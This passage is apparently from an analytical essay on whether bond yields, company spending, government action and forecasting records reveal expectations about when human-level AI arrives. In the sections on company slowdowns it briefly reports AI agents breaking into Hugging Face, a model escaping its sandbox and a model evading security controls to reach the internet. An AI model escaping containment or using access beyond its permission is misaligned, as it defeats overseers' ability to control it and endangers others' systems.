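The claim about ten years is much better supported than the claim about 30 to 50 years. Chow and colleagues' model predicts a yield of 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI, which is 1.2 points too high. That error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues reply that such models are known to overstate the level of rates, and that the difference between two forecasts is more informative. But using the difference requires knowing what the yield would have been if nobody had expected transformative AI, which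 nobody can observe.

### Does the rule hold in practice?

Chow and colleagues found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The evidence covers only a few decades, and many of the periods overlap. Other researchers have found a weak or negative relationship, usually using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. None of the four countries has come close to growing by 30% a year, so applying Chow and colleagues' finding to transformative AI means extending it far beyond the data.

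There is no comparable record for extinction risk, but there is some evidence of how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect shorter lives, though they don't show how a whole bond market would behave.

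Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A richer person has less use for an extra dollar if growth only means more of today's goods, but if it brings new goods, such as a drug that adds 20 healthy years, she may want to save more to buy them. In some economic models where the variety of goods grows, growth expectations can rise without raising yields.

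Bond yields also depend on when the economy changes, which may be long after AI reaches human level. An investor could expect AGI in 2030 and still lend at ordinary rates if she thought companies would take 20 years to make good use of it. Economists in the Chicago Fed study expected 3.5% growth if AI progressed rapidly. With the numbers used above, that would mean a real rate of only 4.5%, and only in the years when growth was that high. If investors shared this growth forecast, yields would be low even if they all expected AGI soon.

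### Can someone who expects AI soon profit from low yields?

If markets are wrong about AI, people with better forecasts should be able to profit by betting against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when yields rise. The usual approximation is that a bond's price falls by its duration (roughly, the average wait for its payments) times the rise in yields. A rise of three percentage points would therefore cut the value of a fund with a 20-year duration by 60%. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors could gain about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds alone. The approximation overstates the loss for such a large rise in yields, since a single payment due in 20 years would lose about 45% of its value, but the gain would still be very large. They think professional investors would be unlikely to pass up so much profit.

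The trade is less attractive than it sounds because it pays only if other investors change their minds while the money is still useful. Someone who expects AI in 2035 might lose money for years before yields rise, and a lender or client might force her to close the position before then. One reader of the essay pointed out that an investor might make a fortune but have only three years of normal life in which to spend it. The winnings would also matter less if AI made everyone rich, and she would never collect them if it killed everyone overnight.

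Chow and colleagues accept that the bet is risky and suggest borrowing to spend or give away the money now, a strategy that doesn't depend on the market correcting itself. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average. But few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at close to the government's rate, so bond prices won't reflect many believers' views this way.

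Another reader argued that traders have no probability of transformative AI in mind, so prices can't reveal one. Someone replied that many employees of the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, where people constantly discuss AI timelines. A third person answered that the firm doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, so any employee who wanted to make this one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

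At least some large bond investors think about AI. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, argues that over the medium term AI may lower the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Chow and colleagues' argument implies the opposite. PIMCO also cites research on how bond yields change when AI companies release new models.

### What yields did when new models came out

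Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at changes in yields instead of their level, so they didn't need to know what yields would be without AI. If investors learn something about the future of AI from a new model, long-term yields should move around its release.

Their September 2025 version covers major releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each release, they compared yields 15 trading days before with yields up to 15 trading days after. They started the window early because outside testers often see a model before the public does. To check whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates.

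Long-term yields fell by a median of more than 0.1 percentage points for most of the government bonds studied, and were still lower three weeks after the release. For 30-year bonds, both ordinary and TIPS, a result this unusual would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.038). The result for ten-year bonds was weaker (p = 0.15 for ordinary bonds).

Yields moved by ordinary amounts around the model releases, but they tended to move in the same direction. This surprised Andrews and Farboodi, who had expected larger movements than usual, some up and some down, because some models would impress investors and others would disappoint them. If a release were major news for the bond market, yields should also have moved further than in other weeks, so the evidence that investors were reacting to AI is weaker than the fall in yields alone suggests.

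Andrews and Farboodi then used a model similar to the r = ρ + γg rule to estimate what investors might have learned. In that model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see a smaller chance of "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (an economy without scarcity). Doom and bliss affect bond prices in the same way because extra money is useless in both. The average release corresponded to a fall of 0.208 percentage points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss. If growth expectations changed instead, expected annual growth fell by 0.104 percentage points, assuming a γ of 2.

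The July 2026 version drops DeepSeek, extends the period to November 2022 through December 2025, and uses a method that allows for overlapping windows. The implied changes in beliefs per release are about half as large, but there are twice as many releases, so the totals hardly change.

| | September 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Releases behind the estimate | 15 | 30 |
| Trading days on each side | 15 | 30 (and 15) |
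| Fall in yearly growth per release, if γ is 2 | 0.104 points | 0.049 points |
| Or fall in yearly chance of doom or bliss per release | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |
| The same fall, added up over all releases | 3.12 points | 2.93 points |

The totals are hard to believe. If investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss fell by three percentage points, it must have started at 3% or higher, unless other news kept raising it between releases. A 3% yearly chance alone would have added about three percentage points to real yields, which were only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they now give more space to other explanations.

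The new version also splits the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier or later around the same time. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that coincided with earlier dates and did not change significantly around the other 13. Investors therefore seem to have bought long-term bonds when AI was progressing faster than expected, though by Chow and colleagues' argument they should have sold them.

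The statistical evidence is stronger for the shorter windows. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the overall result is significant with 15 days on each side of a release (p = 0.039) but not with 30 (p = 0.132). AI companies released so many models in 2025 that every trading day was within 30 trading days of a major release. This leaves no ordinary days that year to compare with the release periods, so the 30-day result depends heavily on the method for separating overlapping effects.

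### Open and closed models

Most of the models in that research are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that makes them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify. It covers 47 models from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the median open one. When Björkegren combined the two kinds, the movements roughly cancelled out. This broader set of releases shows no clear sign that investors' expectations of growth or catastrophe changed.

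The difference between open and closed models is more robust than the rise around open releases, which in some tests is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Perhaps open models lead more companies to borrow to build their own AI systems, which would push rates up. Or investors may expect the gains from open models to reach more people. The release dates may also have coincided with other news by chance.

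Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yield changes between model releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner and those after which they expected it later. The changes also depended little on how capable the models were. Both findings count against using these yield changes to measure when investors expect human-level AI, since a more capable model should shift their expectations more.

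### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The r = ρ + γg rule treats everyone as one average person who gets richer as the economy grows. Real investors may expect to lose their jobs while AI makes other people rich. Whether that expectation raises or lowers interest rates depends on what they can do to protect themselves.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled households competing to own capital before AI arrives. In the main version, AI takes over all human work, and each household receives a share of AI's labour in proportion to the capital it owns when this happens. Every household therefore saves more, but none gets ahead because the others do the same. Returns on capital fall as it accumulates, but interest rates rise because households want compensation for lending money they could have used to buy capital. One-year rates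 reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

If Maresca's model is right, low interest rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But Maresca has since published another model in which AI can lower safe interest rates. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less in future. Those bond buyers then have more reason to save, so yields fall even though the economy as a whole grows faster.

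*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies similar reasoning to shares. AI agents wrote most of the paper, according to its human-written preface. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the fraction that goes to the typical household, so the household consumes 25% less. Shares in AI companies do well in that case, so households buy them as a kind of insurance. With a 1% chance of such an advance in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. High prices for AI shares may therefore reflect a small chance of a frightening outcome rather than an expectation that it will happen soon.

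Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that wealthier investors have more influence on prices, so if a rich minority expects to gain, its reluctance to save should affect rates more than other people's saving does. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Their first point is weaker if the winners already own far more than they can spend. Andrews and Farboodi summarise a model by Caballero in which AI gains go to wealthy households that save most of them, which pushes rates down.

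In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) offer the simpler explanation that faster growth makes it easier for the US government to repay its debts, because tax revenue rises with growth much more than spending does. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt and lower ordinary ten-year yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. By that estimate, a tiny improvement in growth expectations would be enough to explain the 0.09-point fall in yields they measured over 15 days around AI releases.

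If that were the whole explanation, insurance against a US default should also get cheaper around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. The effect is also limited, because the extra yield investors demand for default risk can't fall below zero. It might outweigh the usual effect of slightly faster growth, but not the effect of growth jumping to 30%.

### Real yields in late 2026

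Long-term yields are much higher now than when Chow and colleagues wrote. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. The ordinary 30-year yield reached 5.664% in October and was 5.295% on November 23, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Ordinary ten-year bonds yield about 2.2 points more than inflation-protected ones. If the gap is the same at 30 years, the 30-year real yield is around 3.1%, about 1.5 points higher than in 2022.

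If AI explained that whole rise, Chow and colleagues' model would imply that investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it roughly a 25% chance within 20 years. But the present yield is also close to the 2.8% that the same model predicts without transformative AI. Other causes could easily account for the rise. Two-year government bonds yield almost 4.9% before inflation, so investors are getting high rates even on loans that end before most forecast dates for human-level AI. Government deficits and companies' spending on data centres could also push up long-term rates. When real yields rose by about two percentage points during 2022, Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were more likely causes than AI.

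Their conclusion about very short timelines still holds if it is read as a claim about the economy. Suppose investors gave a 50% chance that 30% growth would begin in two years, roughly what one might expect if the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts came true and the economy responded quickly. With the numbers from the worked example, the ten-year real yield would be about 9%, three times its actual level. If the boom took eight years to begin, the yield would be about 5.4%, and if it took more than ten, the yield would not change. Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates in March 2026, when Halperin discussed why in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

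The evidence for the broader claim, that markets expect no transformative AI for 30 to 50 years, was weak in 2023 and is weaker now. Yields are higher, investors seem to buy bonds on some kinds of good AI news, and economists disagree about whether expecting AI should raise or lower rates. Bond prices suggest that investors do not think explosive economic growth is likely within a few years, but they do not provide a median date to compare with those of researchers or officials.

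## What companies, governments and households do

Many AI companies and some officials have said when they expect human-level AI, so we can compare their actions with their predictions, though nearly every action could have other motives. We can't do this for most bondholders, who have never given a date.

### Data-centre spending as a forecast

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are among the companies that together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues. Their figure dates from 2025 and is probably too low for 2026. They treat the spending as an implicit forecast, partly because earlier AI booms were far smaller. In the 1980s the most ambitious single project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, and big technology companies now spend about 600 times that in a year. (This sets one project against a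 whole industry's building programme, so it exaggerates the difference.)

Sarma and colleagues also explain why the spending could be misleading evidence of when AGI will arrive. The biggest spenders are often the companies that predict AGI soonest, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their predictions. These companies also have few other investments that look as attractive. And a company may build data centres because it fears a rival will reach AGI first, even if it doubts that anyone will reach it soon.

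A company that doubts AGI is near might still spend heavily on it for fear of falling behind its rivals. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion sees only a 10% chance of AGI within five years, but expects to lose half its value if its rivals have AGI and it doesn't. Staying out of the race would cost it 10% of $1.5 trillion, or $150 billion, on average. Keeping up might cost $75 billion a year, or $375 billion over five years. If revenue from ordinary customers covered two-thirds of that, the company would lose $125 billion, which is less than the expected loss from staying out, so it should build. Its data centres alone wouldn't show an outsider whether it doubted AGI would arrive by 2030 or was sure of it.

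### Would ordinary demand be enough?

The spending would be much better evidence of belief in AGI if nothing short of AGI could repay it. We can roughly estimate the revenue needed by assuming that the equipment lasts five years, investors want a 10% yearly return, and half of revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs.

1. Repaying $300 billion over five years takes 300 × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1⁻⁵), or about $79 billion a year.
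2. With running costs included, the revenue needed is twice that, about $158 billion a year.
3. If companies spend $300 billion every year, they will have five years' worth of equipment to pay for at any time, which takes about $790 billion a year.

The table repeats the calculation for higher spending. It also expresses the revenue as a number of subscriptions at $200 a month, the price of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro, and as a share of what the world's workers earn, which I assume is roughly $60 trillion a year.

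| Yearly spending | Yearly revenue needed | Subscriptions at $200 a month | Share of world labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0.8 trillion | 330 million | 1.3% |
| $600 billion | $1.6 trillion | 660 million | 2.6% |
| $900 billion | $2.4 trillion | 990 million | 4.0% |

These sums are very large, but AI that could do most economically valuable work would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If customers pay a third of what AI saves them, the companies need AI that saves between 4% and 12% of labour costs to justify the spending. Good assistants for office workers might save that much while replacing few of them. The 4% to 12% estimate may also be too high, because buildings last longer than chips.

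There are signs of strong demand for current AI products. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Pro subscribers because it was short of computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). One company's shortage doesn't show that customers will pay $800 billion a year, but it is a reason unrelated to AGI to build more data centres.

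Because the chips will be obsolete by about 2031, a company that expected AGI in 2040 and little revenue before then would gain nothing from buying them. The spending therefore suggests that companies expect customers to buy a great deal of AI within about five years, but it is much weaker evidence that they expect AI to match people by then.

### The calls to slow down

The four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They did so even though an AI company that slows down could lose its lead.

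In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow AI development. Progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels would let safety research catch up, and that slowing down did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The other steps, common limits among democracies and then a global agreement, depend on rivals and governments.

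Amodei's first reason implies a short timeline, but his second doesn't, because AI that can attack computer networks may be well below human level at most other work.

AI companies may also have self-interested reasons to want a pause. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation published by EconoTimes, suggests that a pause could head off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A pause would also let companies recoup their spending, and give them a respectable excuse if their models were no longer improving much.

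The last of these suggestions fits the evidence badly, because METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Commercial self-interest is harder to rule out. Amodei has asked for binding laws, which suggests he isn't trying to avoid regulation, but a company can support regulation and still want rules that favor it over its rivals.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI had slowed down before the September calls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay to September and attributes it to a model that got around security controls to reach the internet. The two reports may describe the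 same episode. Either way, a security failure explains the delay without assuming any belief about AGI. The shortage of computing power may also have made pausing cheaper, since OpenAI could use the idle chips to serve customers.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's call for a slowdown. The doubling METR found covers progress since October 2025, and most of that period came before Amodei's essay, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic ignored its own call.

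On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts this as a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei told readers that no security incident had prompted it. (CNN's account, Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), instead describes a pause in general releases. The difference matters, because a company that only withholds a model from customers can go on using it for research.)

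Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. For the sake of argument, he assumes that once AI starts improving itself, it needs six more generations to reach a critical level.

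| Wait per generation | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | about 12 months |
| 90 days | about 18 months |

By this count, the legal proposal could provide the extra year or so that Amodei asked for in September, but Anthropic's own rule could not. These totals are upper limits, because staff can keep doing research with the previous model during the wait.

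The 14-day rule is still the best evidence here that a company believes its own short timeline. It restricts only the use of AI to improve AI, which would be pointless if AI contributed little to research. Fear of hackers or bad publicity would instead be a reason to delay a release. The rule also fits Anthropic's statement after the 2025 Paris summit that it expected extremely capable AI possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. But the rule is a small sacrifice, so it is only weak evidence. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not treat the new limits as a heavy burden.

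Anthropic and OpenAI are both still aiming for much more powerful AI. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, OpenAI proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. A company that sincerely expects superintelligence soon could still race, because it may see more danger in falling behind rivals it considers less careful than in going too fast.

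### What the US government has done

The security practitioners surveyed in 2026, most of whom work or have worked for the US government, gave a median date of 2032 for AGI. The government's actions in 2026 mostly concerned existing models.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare describes the order and its aftermath in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

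The withdrawal shows that the government can act quickly, even when doing so hurts an American company. Officials could have acted because they worried about what those two models could already do, without believing that AGI would arrive by 2032. Two days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported that Amodei wanted more than the order offered, including mandatory tests for loss of control and automated research. Those tests concern what AI might do later, once it needs little human help.

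In late September, six companies signed another voluntary agreement, an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump backed more data centres along with the accord, and that he had rejected a slowdown earlier that month for fear of losing ground to China. A president might do all this because he expected superintelligence by 2030 and wanted to win the race, or because he thought of AI as an important industry, like oil or steel, and had no date in mind.

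Congress has moved more slowly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

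| If Congress passed it in | Most measures would start in | Time left before January 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | July 2028 | 3.5 years |
| January 2028 | July 2029 | 2.5 years |
| January 2029 | July 2030 | 1.5 years |

An 18-month wait is reasonable for someone who expects AGI in 2032, provided Congress acts soon, but it makes little sense for someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view that AI will probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027. But the delay may not reflect anyone's timeline, since any new regulator has to hire staff and write rules.

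### What a government that believed in 2032 might do

A government that gave AGI an even chance by 2032 would have about five years to prepare, and would have to start the slowest work first. It would need its own experts to test models, and recruiting and training them takes years. It would make testing compulsory instead of relying on companies' goodwill. It would also add a case to its long-term budget forecasts in which AI can do most desk jobs, to estimate the effect on income-tax revenue and unemployment benefits. Anthropic's June proposals included wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger social safety net. The order, the accord and the three bills mainly address the safety of AI models, so they do little to prepare for those economic changes.

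A government might also decide in advance what would make it do more. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans that assume longer timelines if AI can on its own complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it takes over more than half of AI research. Agreeing on these triggers early would help with the problem Amodei raises in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

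By this standard the United States is not acting like a country that expects AGI in 2032, although the forced withdrawal and the recent bills are steps in that direction. The practitioners may still have been sincere, since many have left government and those who remain can't pass laws or set budgets. A president or legislator may also accept the date but decide that losing to China is the greater danger.

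Preparation would be ambiguous evidence of what a government expects too, since the government may only be hedging. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like September 11 even if they think these events are unlikely.

### Households and AI staff

There is too little evidence to say whether expecting human-level AI soon changes how AI company staff or members of the public save, borrow, plan for retirement, choose careers or bet.

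We can't infer from total savings when people expect human-level AI, because expecting it soon can be a reason to save either more or less, as in the models of bond prices. Researchers could learn more by asking people when they expect human-level AI and how they think it will affect their income, then tracking the same people's savings for several years. Studies of career choices would also need to ask about expectations, because a student who avoids programming may expect AGI by 2030 or only better coding tools.

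## How each group's short-range forecasts turned out

Many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. AI has done better on tests, and far better in mathematics, than most superforecasters, researchers and members of the public expected. Company leaders mostly predicted more progress than occurred. AI has had little effect on the wider economy, about as most forecasters expected. Whether this record makes early dates for human-level AI more believable depends on how closely test scores reflect AI's ability to do people's jobs.

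### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked in teams and could win prizes for arguing well for their forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers.

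| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts and about 30 superforecasters answered this question. The superforecasters' views were also not very settled. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or change the world just as much. This is hard to reconcile with their 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

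By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's scores on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

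| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave every outcome at least twice the superforecasters' probability. All four outcomes depended on general improvements in language models, so they are far from independent. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI by only between two to one and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) would raise that to about 65 to one, but this would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

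The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extension of the existing trend.

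### Eighteen months of progress

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Todd had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, so many of the forecasts come from that panel, and some are Todd's own. In March 2025 Todd had argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, which many readers dismissed as hype. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI therefore makes Todd look right, so it makes sense to check the figures against other sources where possible.

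| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panellists: about 3 hours by end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
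| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most panellists', so the panel's forecasts were even further off. Epoch AI gives 40.7% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which is consistent with Todd's figure.

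The time-horizon result is less clear-cut. Todd writes that AI had reached the expected three hours by April, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published the score of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. That was just above the public's median forecast for December and slightly below those of the other two groups. All three groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this question gives little evidence about which of them forecast more accurately.

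The revenue figure is also less certain than a test score. Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than earlier reports had suggested. Even if July's total was too high by the same amount, the superforecasters' $90 billion forecast was too low or close to right, given that five months of the year remained.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Things the leaders said would take six months typically took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long as predicted. If that ratio also held for longer forecasts, Demis Hassabis's January 2025 forecast of AGI in "three to five years" could mean three to 15 years.

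Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every year reaches 16% after three years and 64% after five, so a forecaster who adds a few points a year will be nearly right at first but far too low later.

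The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI models with forecasts people made in a single exercise in 2024. Cowen's prediction looks much better than Silver's, but a contest between current AI and current superforecasters would be more convincing.

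### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

One group that expected rapid progress predicted AI test scores well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, which recruited them mostly through X and its own newsletter. Most of those who had worked on or studied AI had done so for five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than published researchers did. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the actual scores at the end of 2025.

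| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The enthusiasts predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Later that year, Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 was still among the higher ones on a panel of distinguished experts. The enthusiasts' largest error was on hacking, partly because many of them thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for such a dangerous skill.

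They did worse on questions about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had shown them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that with the right one they would still have predicted only about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

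### Mathematics

The biggest errors were in mathematics. When surveyed in 2023, published researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2050, and in December 2024 their estimate was around 2054. In 2023 they also thought AI was 22 years from proving even theorems worthy of a top journal, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

In 2025, the expert panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Each problem carries a $1 million prize. Sarma and colleagues note that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving about 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. Todd, who had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, gave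 only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

AI closed that gap within months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture about distances between points in May 2026. In September, 21 months after the survey whose forecast was 2054, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

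On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check each logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

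Knowing about the earlier results did not help forecasters much. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had foreseen this kind of progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

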